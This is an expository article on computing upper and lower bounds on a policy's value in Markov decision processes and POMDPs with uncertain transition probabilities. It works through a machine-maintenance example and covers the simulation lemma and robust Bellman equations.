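# Bounding a Policy's Value from Above and Below When the Transition Model Is Uncertain

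## What is a policy's value, and why state it as an interval?

Planning under uncertainty means choosing a sequence of actions when chance partly decides the results. A planner usually works from a model, which lists the possible situations, the available actions, the probability of each outcome and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for picking actions, and its value is how well it does on average, which the planner can calculate from the model.

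Errors in the transition probabilities can make the calculated value wrong. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) point out in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* that the best policy can be very sensitive to these probabilities, and that in many practical problems the estimates are far from accurate. A planner who has a limit on the error can report an interval instead of a single number, running from the lowest to the highest value the policy has under any model within that limit. The interval contains the policy's true value as long as the limit is correct.

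### Models, policies and value

The usual starting point is a Markov decision process (MDP), which has a set of states and a set of actions. Each state describes everything about the present that matters for the future. The transition model gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) of moving to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. The reward function r(s, a) gives the payoff of that step, with costs as negative numbers.

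For example, a machine can be either good or faulty, and it starts good. In each period a good machine turns faulty with probability p, and a faulty machine stays faulty. The operator can run the machine or stop it. The reward for a period is 1 if the machine runs while good, −4 if it runs while faulty, and 0 if it is stopped.

A policy picks the next action from what the agent has observed and done so far. The value of a policy π under transition probabilities P is the expected total reward:

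V(π, P) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The expectation averages over the sequences of states that can occur under P while the agent follows π. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. If the process goes on forever, γ has to be below 1 to keep the sum finite. Over a fixed number of periods, called the horizon, γ can equal 1. The machine has a horizon of three periods and no discounting. Because the formula contains P as well as π, the same policy can have different values in different models, so a value means little unless we know which model it belongs to.

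### Hidden states, observations and beliefs

The operator cannot see whether the machine is good or faulty and can rely only on an alarm. After each transition, the alarm sounds with probability 0.8 if the machine is faulty and 0.1 if it is good. This turns the MDP into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which the agent receives noisy observations instead of the state. *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (Kraske, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard definition, which adds to an MDP a set of observations, a function Z(o | a, s′) for the probability of observation o after action a leads to state s′, and a starting belief.

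A belief is a probability distribution over states. The agent computes it from its history, that is, from the actions it has taken and the observations it has received. After taking action a and receiving observation o, an agent with belief b moves to the new belief

b′(s′) ∝ Z(o | a, s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

The sum applies the transition model to the old belief. The factor Z then gives more weight to the states that fit the observation, and ∝ means that the agent rescales the results to add up to 1.

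Suppose p = 0.10, so that after the first transition, before the operator checks the alarm, the machine is faulty with probability 0.10. If the alarm sounds, the weights are 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 for faulty and 0.1 × 0.90 = 0.09 for good, so the probability of a fault rises to 0.08/0.17, or about 0.47. If the alarm stays silent, the weights are 0.02 and 0.81, and the probability falls to about 0.024. Running a machine that is faulty with probability b earns an average of (1 − b) − 4b = 1 − 5b in that period, which is a loss when b exceeds 0.2. So it makes sense to stop when the alarm sounds, even though the machine is still slightly more likely to be good than faulty.

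The policy to evaluate is to run the machine in periods 0, 1 and 2, but stop for good at the first alarm. An operator can follow it without calculating any belief, because they only need to remember whether the alarm has sounded. Such a policy is a finite-state controller, which has a finite number of memory nodes. Each node fixes an action, and the next observation determines the next node. The machine policy has two nodes, one for running the machine before any alarm and one for keeping it stopped afterwards.

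### The value of the machine policy

We find the value by tracking the probability that the machine is running and good and the probability that it is running and faulty. In period 0 the machine is certain to be running and good. It runs in period 1 only if the alarm was silent after the first transition. The alarm was silent if the machine stayed good and there was no false alarm, which has probability 0.9(1 − p), or if the machine turned faulty and the alarm missed the fault, which has probability 0.2p.

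Period 2 has three cases. The machine may have stayed good through two silent transitions, with probability 0.81(1 − p)². It may have turned faulty at the second transition and the alarm missed it, with probability 0.9(1 − p) × p × 0.2 = 0.18p(1 − p). Or it may have turned faulty at the first transition and the alarm missed it twice, with probability 0.2p × 0.2 = 0.04p. The expected reward in each period is the probability of running a good machine minus four times the probability of running a faulty one.

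| Period | Running and good | Running and faulty | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9(1 − p) | 0.2p | 0.9 − 1.7p |
| 2 | 0.81(1 − p)² | 0.18p(1 − p) + 0.04p | 0.81 − 2.50p + 1.53p² |

The last column adds up to

V(p) = 2.71 − 4.20p + 1.53p²

With p = 0.10 the value is 2.305. Even a machine that never fails would bring in 2.71 on average rather than 3, because false alarms sometimes make the operator stop it.

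### From one model to a set of models

The figure of 0.10 is an estimate in the reference model, the single model the planner works with, which many papers call the nominal model. The true system can differ from this model because there was little data or because the system has changed since the data was collected. Kraske and colleagues mention calibration drift and sensor degradation as typical causes in robotics.

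To say how far off the reference model may be, the planner needs a measure of distance between probability distributions. A common choice is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(s′) − Q(s′)|

The total variation distance runs from 0, for identical distributions, to 1, for distributions with no outcome in common. It is also the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to any one event. A good machine's next state has the distribution (0.90, 0.10) in the reference model. If the true distribution is (0.85, 0.15), the distance is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. With only two possible next states, the distance is the error in p. Some papers leave out the factor of ½. The survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes models of this kind with the undivided sum, so its error bound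 of 0.10 is a total variation distance of 0.05.

A discrepancy bound, or radius, is a limit on the distance between the reference model and the true model. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) requires the total variation distance to be at most ρ for every state and action. The planner may get ρ from statistics or from knowledge of the domain. ρ can also vary between states and actions, as in the survey by Suilen and colleagues. In the machine example, ρ is 0.05 when the machine is good and 0 when it is faulty, since a faulty machine certainly stays faulty. The alarm probabilities are also assumed to be known exactly.

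The uncertainty set consists of all the models that the discrepancy bound allows. In the machine example, these are the models with p between 0.05 and 0.15. Researchers often describe the search through this set as a game against "nature", an imagined opponent who picks the worst model in it. The set is rectangular if nature can choose the probabilities for each state and action independently. Suilen and colleagues give an example of a set that is not rectangular. In it, the probability of reaching a certain state under one action must be exactly twice the probability of reaching it under another, so nature cannot choose the two independently.

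The interval can also depend on whether the transition probabilities may change over time. The shorter conference paper by Nilim and El Ghaoui, *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, separates stationary uncertainty, where the unknown probabilities stay fixed, from time-varying uncertainty, where they may change at every step. The machine has one fixed but unknown p. Allowing a different probability at each of the two transitions would not change the bounds, because the policy's value falls when either probability rises. The lower bound would still use 0.15 both times, and the upper bound 0.05 both times. In general, letting the probabilities vary over time can widen the interval but never narrow it.

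### The value interval

A value interval is a lower and an upper bound that enclose the policy's value in every model of the uncertainty set. The tightest one runs from the minimum of the value over the set to the maximum:

[ min V(π, P), max V(π, P) ], with P ranging over the uncertainty set

The minimum is the policy's robust value. In *Robust dynamic programming*, Iyengar (2002) calls the maximum the optimistic value and notes that the policy's value under any model in the set lies between the two.

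For the machine the two ends are easy to find. The slope of V(p) is −4.20 + 3.06p, which is negative for every probability p, so the value falls steadily as faults become more likely. The lowest value in the set therefore belongs to p = 0.15 and the highest to p = 0.05:

- V(0.15) = 2.71 − 0.63 + 0.034 = 2.114
- V(0.05) = 2.71 − 0.21 + 0.004 = 2.504

An error of up to 0.05 in the failure probability therefore turns the single figure of 2.305 into an interval from 2.114 to 2.504. The lower end is 0.191 below 2.305 and the upper end is 0.199 above it. These distances differ because the formula has a squared term. Any wider interval that contains this one, such as 2.0 to 2.6, also includes the value in every model, so it is a correct value interval but a less informative one. Planners often get looser intervals in practice, since most models are too large for the minimum and maximum to be calculated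 from a formula in one variable.

The interval is guaranteed to contain the policy's true value only if the true model lies within ρ of the reference model. Shazman and colleagues assume this when they describe the robust value as a lower bound on the true value. If the real failure probability is 0.25, the policy is worth about 1.756, which is outside the interval. The interval also doesn't show which of the values inside it are more likely. A planner would need a probability distribution over p to treat 2.305 as more probable than 2.114, and the discrepancy bound does not supply one.

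### Three different things called bounds

Papers use "bounds" to mean at least three things, and a planner can have all of them for the same problem.

The value interval above reflects uncertainty about the transition model. Its width comes from the size of the uncertainty set, and for a given set, more computation cannot shrink it below the gap between the policy's minimum and maximum values.

A statistical confidence interval expresses uncertainty due to a finite sample. Suppose the planner estimates V(p) by simulating the machine many times with p = 0.10 and averaging the total rewards. The total reward of a single run has a standard deviation of about 1.31, so 10,000 runs give a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly ±0.026 around the average. Kraske and colleagues note that the error of such simulations shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so halving the interval's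 width takes four times as many runs. But all of these runs use the reference model. If p is really 0.15, the true value is 2.114, which is far outside the confidence interval, and more runs would only narrow the interval around the wrong value.

The interval can also have a statistical confidence level. Iyengar constructs uncertainty sets from confidence regions for the transition probabilities. If failure records give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.15 for p, then the policy's value lies between 2.114 and 2.504 with at least 95 percent confidence. This confidence comes from data about the real machine and doesn't depend on the number of simulated runs.

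When the model is known, bounds on the best achievable value reflect uncertainty from unfinished computation. If p is known to be 0.10, no policy can earn more than 1 per period, so 3 is an upper bound. Ignoring the alarm and never stopping earns 1 + 0.5 + 0.05 = 1.55 on average, so 1.55 is a lower bound. Checking the remaining choices shows that the best value is 2.307, slightly above the 2.305 earned by stopping for good at the first alarm. The best policy for this p also stops when the alarm sounds, but it restarts the machine in period 2 if the alarm sounded after the first transition and stayed silent after the second, because the belief that the machine is faulty is then about 0.196, just under the break-even point of 0.2. Haddad and Monmege use bounds of this type in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*. Value iteration, the standard method for solving an MDP, improves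 an estimate step by step, but it is hard to know when the estimate is close enough. Interval iteration approaches the answer from both below and above, so the gap between the two bounds limits the remaining error.

Confusing these last bounds with a value interval can have serious consequences. When a planning program reports upper and lower bounds of 2.31 and 2.30, it has nearly finished its calculation for the model it was given, but the small gap is no evidence that the model is right.

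### Origins of the field

Researchers have studied uncertain transition probabilities for nearly as long as they have studied MDPs. Silver (1963) treated the problem in an MIT technical report, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*. Satia and Lave (1973), in *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, analysed it both as a game and with Bayesian probabilities. They obtained upper and lower bounds on the expected return by solving a best-case and a worst-case version of the problem. White and Eldeib (1994), in *Markov Decision Processes with Imprecise Transition Probabilities*, described the possible probabilities by a finite number of linear inequalities, which they thought suited both statistical confidence limits and verbal statements of likelihood.

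The study of value intervals in their own right goes back to the work of Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean on bounded-parameter MDPs, whose main paper appeared in 2000. A bounded-parameter MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability and each reward, so it represents a set of ordinary MDPs. Wu and Koutsoukos (2008), in *Reachability analysis of uncertain systems using bounded-parameter Markov decision processes*, restate the central definition, in which a policy's interval value function gives, for each state, the lowest and highest value the policy has there in any MDP of the set.

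Robust dynamic programming came from operations research at about the same time. Dynamic programming computes values backwards from the last period, and the robust version assumes the worst transition probabilities in the uncertainty set at each step. Iyengar developed it independently of Nilim and El Ghaoui, and both versions appeared in journals in 2005. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with the first efficient methods for uncertainty sets based on confidence regions, but objects that an early version of their work did not show that the backward calculation gives the true worst case. He argues that this requires the set to be rectangular, a condition he took from economists' work on decisions with several possible priors. Nilim and El Ghaoui had doubts about using a separate interval for each probability, because they thought such intervals represent statistical error poorly and lead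 to overly cautious policies.

Most of this work looks for the policy with the highest robust value, and papers often use "robust value" to mean that maximum. Evaluating a given policy is easier when the agent can see the state and the uncertainty set is rectangular. Nilim and El Ghaoui include it as a special case of their method, omitting only the step that picks the best action.

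## How far can a policy's value move if the model is wrong by a given amount?

The simulation lemma limits how much any policy's value can change, using only the discrepancy bound, the range of the rewards and the discount factor or horizon. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, trace it to a 2002 paper by Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh on how an agent should explore an unfamiliar environment. Kearns and Singh asked how accurately an agent can evaluate a policy after trying each action a certain number of times in each state. They bounded the error in each transition probability separately, but the derivation below follows later authors in bounding the error in the whole next-state distribution.

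### Running two copies of the process

Let e be the largest total variation distance, over all states and actions, between the next-state distributions of the true model P and the reference model P̂. Suppose for now that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the reward function is correct. The proof compares two copies of the process, one under P and the other under P̂, that start in the same state and follow the same policy π.

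Two distributions at a total variation distance of e share a probability of 1 − e, which is the sum over all outcomes of the smaller of their two probabilities. For the good machine, (0.90, 0.10) and (0.85, 0.15) share 0.85 + 0.10 = 0.95. We can therefore draw the next states of the two copies jointly, so that they are identical with probability 0.95 while each copy still follows its own model. This joint draw, called a coupling, doesn't alter either process taken alone, so it doesn't change the policy's value in either model.

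While the copies are together, they are in the same state and the policy picks the same action for both. The next draw then keeps them together with probability at least 1 − e. After t transitions they are still together with probability at least (1 − e)ᵗ, so they have separated with probability at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ. In the worst case, separated copies never meet again, and one earns 1 in every later period while the other earns 0. The expected rewards in period t therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − e)ᵗ, and the discounted sum over all periods is

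|V(π, P) − V(π, P̂)| ≤ Σₜ γᵗ [1 − (1 − e)ᵗ] = γe / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − e)))

If the rewards have a different range, the right-hand side is multiplied by the difference between the largest and smallest reward. The reference value plus or minus this amount gives a value interval.

Lobel and Parr prove the same formula by tracking the overlap between the two state distributions from one step to the next. Their version also allows an error of up to ε in the reward function, which adds ε/(1 − γ(1 − e)) to the bound.

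### The more common formula

Many papers use a looser bound, γe/(1 − γ)². Its usual proof works with D, the largest difference between the policy's values in the two models from any state. One transition misplaces at most a probability of e, and the values of two next states differ by at most 1/(1 − γ). The difference that remains after the transition is at most D, discounted by γ. Together these give

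D ≤ γe/(1 − γ) + γD

and solving for D gives the common formula. Lobel and Parr point out that this argument lets the process misplace another e of probability at every step. With e = 0.01 the total passes 1 after 100 steps, although two copies cannot separate with a probability above 1. The coupling proof avoids this because only copies that are still together can separate.

For e = 0.01 and rewards from 0 to 1, the two formulas compare as follows:

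| Discount factor γ | Largest possible value | Coupling bound | Common formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 3.2 | 3.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 909 | 9,990 |

The formulas nearly agree when e is much smaller than 1 − γ. In the last row, the common formula gives an error bound ten times the largest possible value.

The coupling bound cannot be improved without further assumptions, because Lobel and Parr give an example that reaches it. In one model, an agent stays forever in a state with reward 1 per period. In the other, it moves with probability e in each period to a state with reward 0 and stays there. The values are 1/(1 − γ) and 1/(1 − γ(1 − e)), and their difference equals the bound. If the first model is the reference, the example reaches only the lower end of the interval, since no policy's value can exceed 1/(1 − γ).

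### Growth with the horizon

Without discounting, the sum over H periods is H − (1 − (1 − e)ᴴ)/e. For small eH this is close to eH(H − 1)/2, so doubling the horizon roughly quadruples the bound. An early separation adds more to the bound than a late one because it can affect every later reward. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the same quadratic growth in the discounted case, where 1/(1 − γ) is the effective horizon.

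If there is a single reward at the end, the growth is only linear. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (Lee, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies predicting a computer program's final score by simulating its run in H stages. For a score between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the error from the simulation by the smaller of 1 and H·e. The coupling argument gives the slightly tighter bound 1 − (1 − e)ᴴ, which is 0.63 rather than 1 for 100 stages and e = 0.01.

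A correct bound can still be too wide to help the planner. As a share of the largest possible value, the coupling bound is γe/(1 − γ + γe), which reaches one half when e = (1 − γ)/γ, or about 0.0101 for γ = 0.99. At that error, the interval for a policy with a reference value of 50 out of 100 covers practically every possible value. A policy with a reference value of 90 still has a useful lower bound of about 40, but the common formula would put that lower bound below zero. To keep the coupling bound within 10 percent of the largest possible value at γ = 0.99, the planner needs an e of about 0.0011 or less.

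These are worst cases, and long simulations can work much better in practice. In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026) trained agents using recorded data and learned models. Their simulated runs routinely lasted 64 to 512 steps, and the agents performed about as well as those trained with leading methods that penalise unfamiliar actions. The runs stopped early when the learned models disagreed too much, which kept the agents away from the least reliable predictions. This is evidence that errors can build up more slowly than the lemma allows, but it gives no guarantee for a particular policy.

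### Hidden states

The proof also works for a POMDP, because a POMDP becomes an ordinary MDP if the full history of observations and actions counts as the state. A policy that depends on the history then becomes an ordinary policy. Jiang (2025) explains this in general terms in *Selecting Belief-State Approximations in Simulators with Latent States*.

In the coupling, the two copies are together if they have the same hidden state and the same history. When they are together, their next hidden states agree with probability at least 1 − e. If those states agree and the observation probabilities are correct, the copies can receive the same observation, so their histories still match and the policy picks the same action for both. The agent doesn't need to see the hidden state, because only the proof uses it.

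The lemma compares the results of one policy in two worlds, so the policy must stay fixed. The way the agent computes its beliefs is part of that policy. An agent that uses the reference model to compute them therefore keeps doing so in the real world, even though the beliefs may be wrong. Two copies of the agent with the same history then reach the same belief and take the same action. If the agent switched to the true model to update its beliefs, it would be following a different policy.

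Applying the lemma to beliefs instead of histories would be a mistake. If p = 0.10, the operator's belief in a fault after the first transition becomes 0.47 or 0.024, depending on the alarm. If p = 0.15 and the operator knows it, the belief becomes 0.59 or 0.038. The two distributions over beliefs have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, even though the transition models differ by only 0.05.

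If the observation probabilities are also off by up to eₒ in total variation distance, the copies stay together at each step with probability at least (1 − e)(1 − eₒ), so they separate with probability at most e + eₒ. An error in the starting belief adds a chance that the copies differ from the start.

For the machine, e is 0.05 and the rewards range from −4 to 1, a difference of 5. The copies agree in period 0, and the probability that they have separated is at most 0.05 by period 1 and at most 0.0975 by period 2. The value can therefore differ from 2.305 by at most 5 × (0.05 + 0.0975) = 0.74, so it lies between 1.57 and 3.04. The exact interval extends only about 0.2 either way. If the alarm probabilities could also be off by 0.02, the bound would grow to 1.01.

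The lemma is so loose here because it assumes that separated copies differ by the full 5 in every period, but the alarm usually stops a faulty machine. In the period after a transition, a good machine earns 0.9 on average. A faulty one runs with probability 0.2 and loses 4 when it does, so it earns −0.8 on average, which is only 1.7 less.

### Weighting errors by visits

A planner who knows more than e can start from an exact formula for the difference in value:

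V(π, P) − V(π, P̂) = γ Σ d(s, a) Σ [P(s′ | s, a) − P̂(s′ | s, a)] V̂(s′)

The first sum runs over states and actions, and the second over next states. d(s, a) is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes action a in state s in the true model, and V̂(s′) is the policy's value from s′ onwards in the reference model. The derivation uses a process that follows the true model for t steps and the reference model afterwards. Following the true model for one more step changes the value by that step's contribution to the sum, and adding up these changes for all t gives the total difference.

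If e(s, a) is the error limit for each state and action, and rewards again lie between 0 and 1, the difference is at most γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of d(s, a)·e(s, a). A large error in a state that the policy almost never visits therefore adds little to the bound. But the planner doesn't know d, because d depends on the true model. The formula also holds if the models swap roles, with the visits coming from the reference model and the values from the true one. The planner can then calculate the visits, but has to assume the largest possible spread for the unknown values.

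For the machine, this lowers the bound only slightly, from 0.74 to 0.70. An error in the first transition can affect two periods and contributes at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.50. An error in the second transition matters only if the machine is still good and running beforehand, which has probability 0.81 in the reference model, so it contributes at most 0.81 × 0.05 × 5 = 0.20.

*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) uses visit weights with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is another measure of the difference between distributions, based on the average logarithm of the ratio of the true to the predicted probabilities. The paper's bound grows with the square root of the visit-weighted divergence. The KL divergence is useful because standard methods for fitting models to data are already designed to make it small.

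However, the weights have to match the policy. Most models learn from data that another policy collected, and Dann and colleagues warn that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail at one crucial transition that a new policy visits repeatedly. The survey of model-based reinforcement learning covers a version of the lemma for this case that adds a term for the difference between the two policies to the average error in the data.

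### Using the spread of next-state values

The common formula assumes that misplaced probability can move from the best possible future to the worst. A planner that has calculated V̂ can use those values instead. Misplacing a probability of e(s, a) changes the expected next value by at most e(s, a) times the difference between the highest and lowest V̂ among the possible next states. The policy's value then changes by at most γ/(1 − γ) times the largest such product.

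This changes the bound a lot for the machine. After the first transition, and before the operator checks the alarm, the rest of the policy is worth 1.557 if the machine is good and −0.960 if it is faulty, a spread of 2.517. After the second transition the spread is 1.7. The bound becomes 0.05 × (2.517 + 1.7) = 0.211, close to the exact distances of 0.191 and 0.199. Almost all of the remaining gap comes from ignoring the chance that the operator stopped the machine before the second transition.

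The spread has to include every state that the true model can reach, even if the reference model gives it probability zero. If the machine could also catch fire at a cost of 100, leaving out that state would make the bound invalid.

*Sensitivity to Information Channel and Model Perturbations in Partially Observable Stochastic Control* (Demirci, Kara and Yüksel, 2025) proves a related result for a policy that chooses actions from beliefs. It compares the policy's expected next value under the two models, which can give a tighter bound than multiplying the distance between the models by the spread of the values. In an example from Dann and colleagues, a television in the background shows random static, which the simulator leaves out. The simulated and real observations are then very different, and the total variation distance can be close to 1. But every policy has the same value in both, and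 the expected next values agree exactly, because nothing the agent cares about depends on the static.

### Wasserstein distance and smooth values

Total variation distance treats a small error the same as a large one. If the reference model puts a robot at exactly 1.00 metre and the robot ends up at exactly 1.01 metres, the two distributions have no outcome in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance accounts for the size of the error. It is the smallest average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other, which is 0.01 metres here.

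Wasserstein distance helps if nearby states have similar values. Suppose the policy's reference value is Lipschitz with constant L, meaning that it changes by at most L per unit of distance between states. A model error of w in Wasserstein distance then changes the expected next value by at most Lw, and the policy's total value by at most γLw/(1 − γ). With L = 2 and γ = 0.95, an error of 0.01 metres changes the total value by at most 0.38.

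The hard part is finding L. A robot next to a cliff can fall by moving one more centimetre, so the value may jump at the edge. A policy can also create a jump by switching actions at a threshold. Demirci and colleagues give a formula for L when the policy is optimal in the reference model, under conditions on the costs and the dynamics. For other policies, the planner has to show separately that the value is smooth.

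### The loss from planning with the wrong model

A planner often uses the reference model to choose a policy as well as to evaluate one. The loss is then the value of the best policy minus the value of the chosen one, both measured in the true model. Mastin and Jaillet study this loss in *Loss Bounds for Uncertain Transition Probabilities in Markov Decision Processes* (2012).

The simulation lemma limits the loss from choosing the policy that looks best in the reference model. Let B be the bound on the change in any one policy's value. The reference model can undervalue the truly best policy by at most B and overvalue the chosen policy by at most B. Since the chosen policy's value in the reference model is at least as high as the truly best policy's, the loss is at most 2B. Lobel and Parr use this argument to extend their result. For e = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, the limit is about 6.4 out of 20.

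A small example shows that the loss can be this large. In its starting state, an agent can work, which gives a reward of 0.19 per period, or wait, which gives 0. Either way, it stays in that state with probability 0.99 and otherwise moves permanently to a good state that gives a reward of 1 per period or a bad state that gives 0. In the reference model, waiting leads to the good state and working to the bad one, and the true model reverses these destinations. Both actions are worth 3.19 in the reference model, so the planner may choose to wait. In the true model, waiting is worth 0 and working is worth 6.39. The loss is exactly 2B, although each transition distribution is off by only 0.01.

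The limit of 2B also holds for POMDPs, with e + eₒ as the chance of separation per step. It covers the usual case of an agent that plans with the reference model and keeps using that model to update its beliefs.

### The bounds of Demirci and colleagues

Demirci and colleagues derive bounds for POMDPs that may have infinitely many states. They turn the POMDP into an MDP whose states are beliefs, and measure the distance between belief distributions with Wasserstein and similar distances, because two belief distributions may have no outcome in common. The paper's total variation distance runs from 0 to 2, so the formula below is converted to a 0-to-1 scale.

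They consider costs instead of rewards. Let K₁ limit how fast the cost changes with the state, let D be the largest distance between two states, and let K₂ limit how strongly a difference between two beliefs carries over to the next step. If γK₂ is below 1, the lowest achievable costs in the two models differ by at most

γ/(1 − γ) · K₁/(1 − γK₂) · 3D(e + eₒ)

They also bound the loss from using a policy that is optimal in the wrong model. The first bound assumes the agent takes its policy from the wrong model but updates its beliefs with the true one. The second assumes the agent uses the wrong model for both, which is the realistic case when nobody knows the true model. The second bound has additional terms because every belief update introduces a new error. Both bounds allow for a wrong starting belief.

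The condition on K₂ is hard to meet. For the machine with p = 0.10, their formulas give a K₂ of at least 2.16, so the bounds would apply only with a discount factor below about 0.46. In another example, the state lies between 0 and 1 and moves with roughly Gaussian noise. There, K₂ is guaranteed to be below 1 for every sensor only if the noise has a standard deviation above about 1.2, which is more than the length of the state space.

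Even where the condition holds, the simulation lemma can give a tighter bound. Consider an example with costs between 0 and 1, K₁ = D = 1, K₂ = 0.5, γ = 0.9, and errors of 0.01 in both the transitions and the observations. For an agent that uses the wrong model throughout, the general bound on the extra cost is about 24, although the total cost cannot exceed 10. A sharper version, which also requires the reference model to have a K₂ of 0.5, gives about 5. The simulation lemma's limit of 2B is about 3 and doesn't use K₂.

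The main advantage of Demirci and colleagues' approach is that it can use the Wasserstein distance to measure error in the transition model. When a planner replaces a continuous state space with a grid, the total variation distance to the true model can stay at its maximum however fine the grid is, which makes the simulation lemma useless. The Wasserstein distance shrinks with the size of the cells, and so do the bounds based on it.

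A bound based on the size of the model's error requires observation probabilities that change gradually with the state. Suppose a target is at position 0 or 0.5 with equal probability, and a sensor reports whether its position is at least 0.5. The agent can then tell from the reading where the target is. If the approximate model puts the second position at 0.499, an error of only 0.001, the sensor gives the same reading in both cases and the agent can't tell them apart.

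Demirci and colleagues show by examples that the distance between the belief distributions can grow in proportion to the model error, so no bound on it can shrink faster than the error does. The constant in their total variation bound on this distance is at most 1.5 times the smallest that could work. Their bounds on cost multiply the distance by further worst-case factors, and they give no example in which the cost changes by as much as these bounds allow.

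## How are the tightest bounds computed once the uncertainty set is given?

The simulation lemma reduces the model error to a single number, so its interval has to allow for errors that would barely affect the policy. A planner with the whole uncertainty set can calculate the policy's lowest and highest values directly. If the agent sees the state and the set is rectangular, this takes little more computation than evaluating the policy in one model.

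### The robust Bellman equation and its mirror image

In a single model, the value of a state equals the immediate reward plus the discounted average value of the next state. This is the Bellman equation. The robust version replaces the model's next-state distribution with the worst one that the uncertainty set allows. For a policy that takes action π(s) in state s, it is

V_low(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ min Σ P(s′) V_low(s′)

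where P ranges over the allowed next-state distributions for s and π(s). The optimistic version has a maximum in place of the minimum:

V_high(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ max Σ P(s′) V_high(s′)

If the policy randomises, the right-hand sides average over its actions. To solve either equation, the planner puts a guess for the values into the right-hand side, uses the result as the next guess, and repeats. With a finite horizon, the planner sets the values after the last period to zero, and one update per period gives the exact answer.

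With an infinite horizon, the updates converge because each one brings any two guesses closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most D in any state. Under any one distribution, their expected next values also differ by at most D. The distribution that is worst for one guess gives the other at most D more, so their minima differ by at most D, and the same holds for their maxima. After discounting, the new guesses differ by at most γD, so each update multiplies the distance to the solution by at most γ. Suilen and Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, credit this result to Iyengar.

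The solution V_low is the policy's lowest value over the set. No model in the set can give less, because nature's minimum already takes that model's distributions into account. The model that combines the worst distributions for all states gives exactly V_low, and rectangularity guarantees that this model belongs to the set. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lp Uncertainty Sets* (Asadi, Montaseri and colleagues, 2026) notes that in discounted problems with an infinite horizon, nature also gains nothing by changing its choices over time or reacting to the past. With a finite horizon, the worst distribution can differ from one period to the next.

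For example, suppose the operator can see whether the machine is good or faulty, and repairs it whenever it is faulty. A good machine earns 1 per period and turns faulty with probability 0.10. A faulty one earns nothing, and each period's repair succeeds with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9 and an infinite horizon, a good machine is worth 8.59 in the reference model. Let both probabilities be off by up to 0.05. A good machine is worth more than a faulty one, so nature's worst choices are a failure probability of 0.15 and a repair probability of 0.45:

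V_low(good) = 1 + 0.9 [0.85 V_low(good) + 0.15 V_low(faulty)]

V_low(faulty) = 0.9 [0.45 V_low(good) + 0.55 V_low(faulty)]

The solution is 7.89 for a good machine and 6.33 for a faulty one. The optimistic equations, with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.55, give 9.30 and 7.73. A good machine's value therefore lies between 7.89 and 9.30. The coupling bound from the simulation lemma allows a change of 3.10 in either direction, which gives an interval from 5.49 to 10, the largest possible value.

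The starting guess decides whether the planner can stop early. If the lower calculation starts from the smallest possible value, its results rise towards V_low and never pass it. If the upper calculation starts from the largest possible value, its results fall towards V_high. The planner then has a correct value interval after every update:

| Updates | Lower bound, good machine | Upper bound, good machine |
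|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 | 5.28 | 9.59 |
| 20 | 6.98 | 9.40 |
| 50 | 7.85 | 9.30 |
| Limit | 7.89 | 9.30 |

### Finding nature's worst distribution

Each update solves a small optimisation problem for every state, finding the distribution in the uncertainty set with the lowest expected next value. For a total variation set, a short procedure solves this problem exactly.

Suppose an action leads to one of three states with values 10, 6 and 0 and reference probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the expected value is 6.8. A total variation distance of 0.3 allows up to 0.3 of the probability to move between states. Moving probability from a state with value x to one with value y changes the expectation by the amount moved times y − x. The expectation therefore falls most when 0.3 moves from the best state to the worst. It rises most when probability moves to the best state, starting with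 probability from the worst. The worst state has only 0.2, so the other 0.1 comes from the state with value 6.

| | Value 10 | Value 6 | Value 0 | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 6.8 |
| Worst case | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Best case | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 9.2 |

Using 0.3 times the spread of 10 as the maximum change would also give 3.8 for the worst case, but 9.8 for the best case. The exact calculation is tighter because it accounts for how much probability each state has.

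For any number of next states, the procedure for the worst case is:

1. Sort the possible next states by value.
2. Take probability from the state with the highest value, then from the next highest, and so on, until the total reaches ρ or only the lowest state is left.
3. Add everything taken to the state with the lowest value.

Reversing the order gives the best case. Sorting n states takes on the order of n log n steps, and the rest takes a single pass through the list. *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2018) gives an exact algorithm of similar speed for this problem that also works for weighted distances, in which errors at some states count for more than at others.

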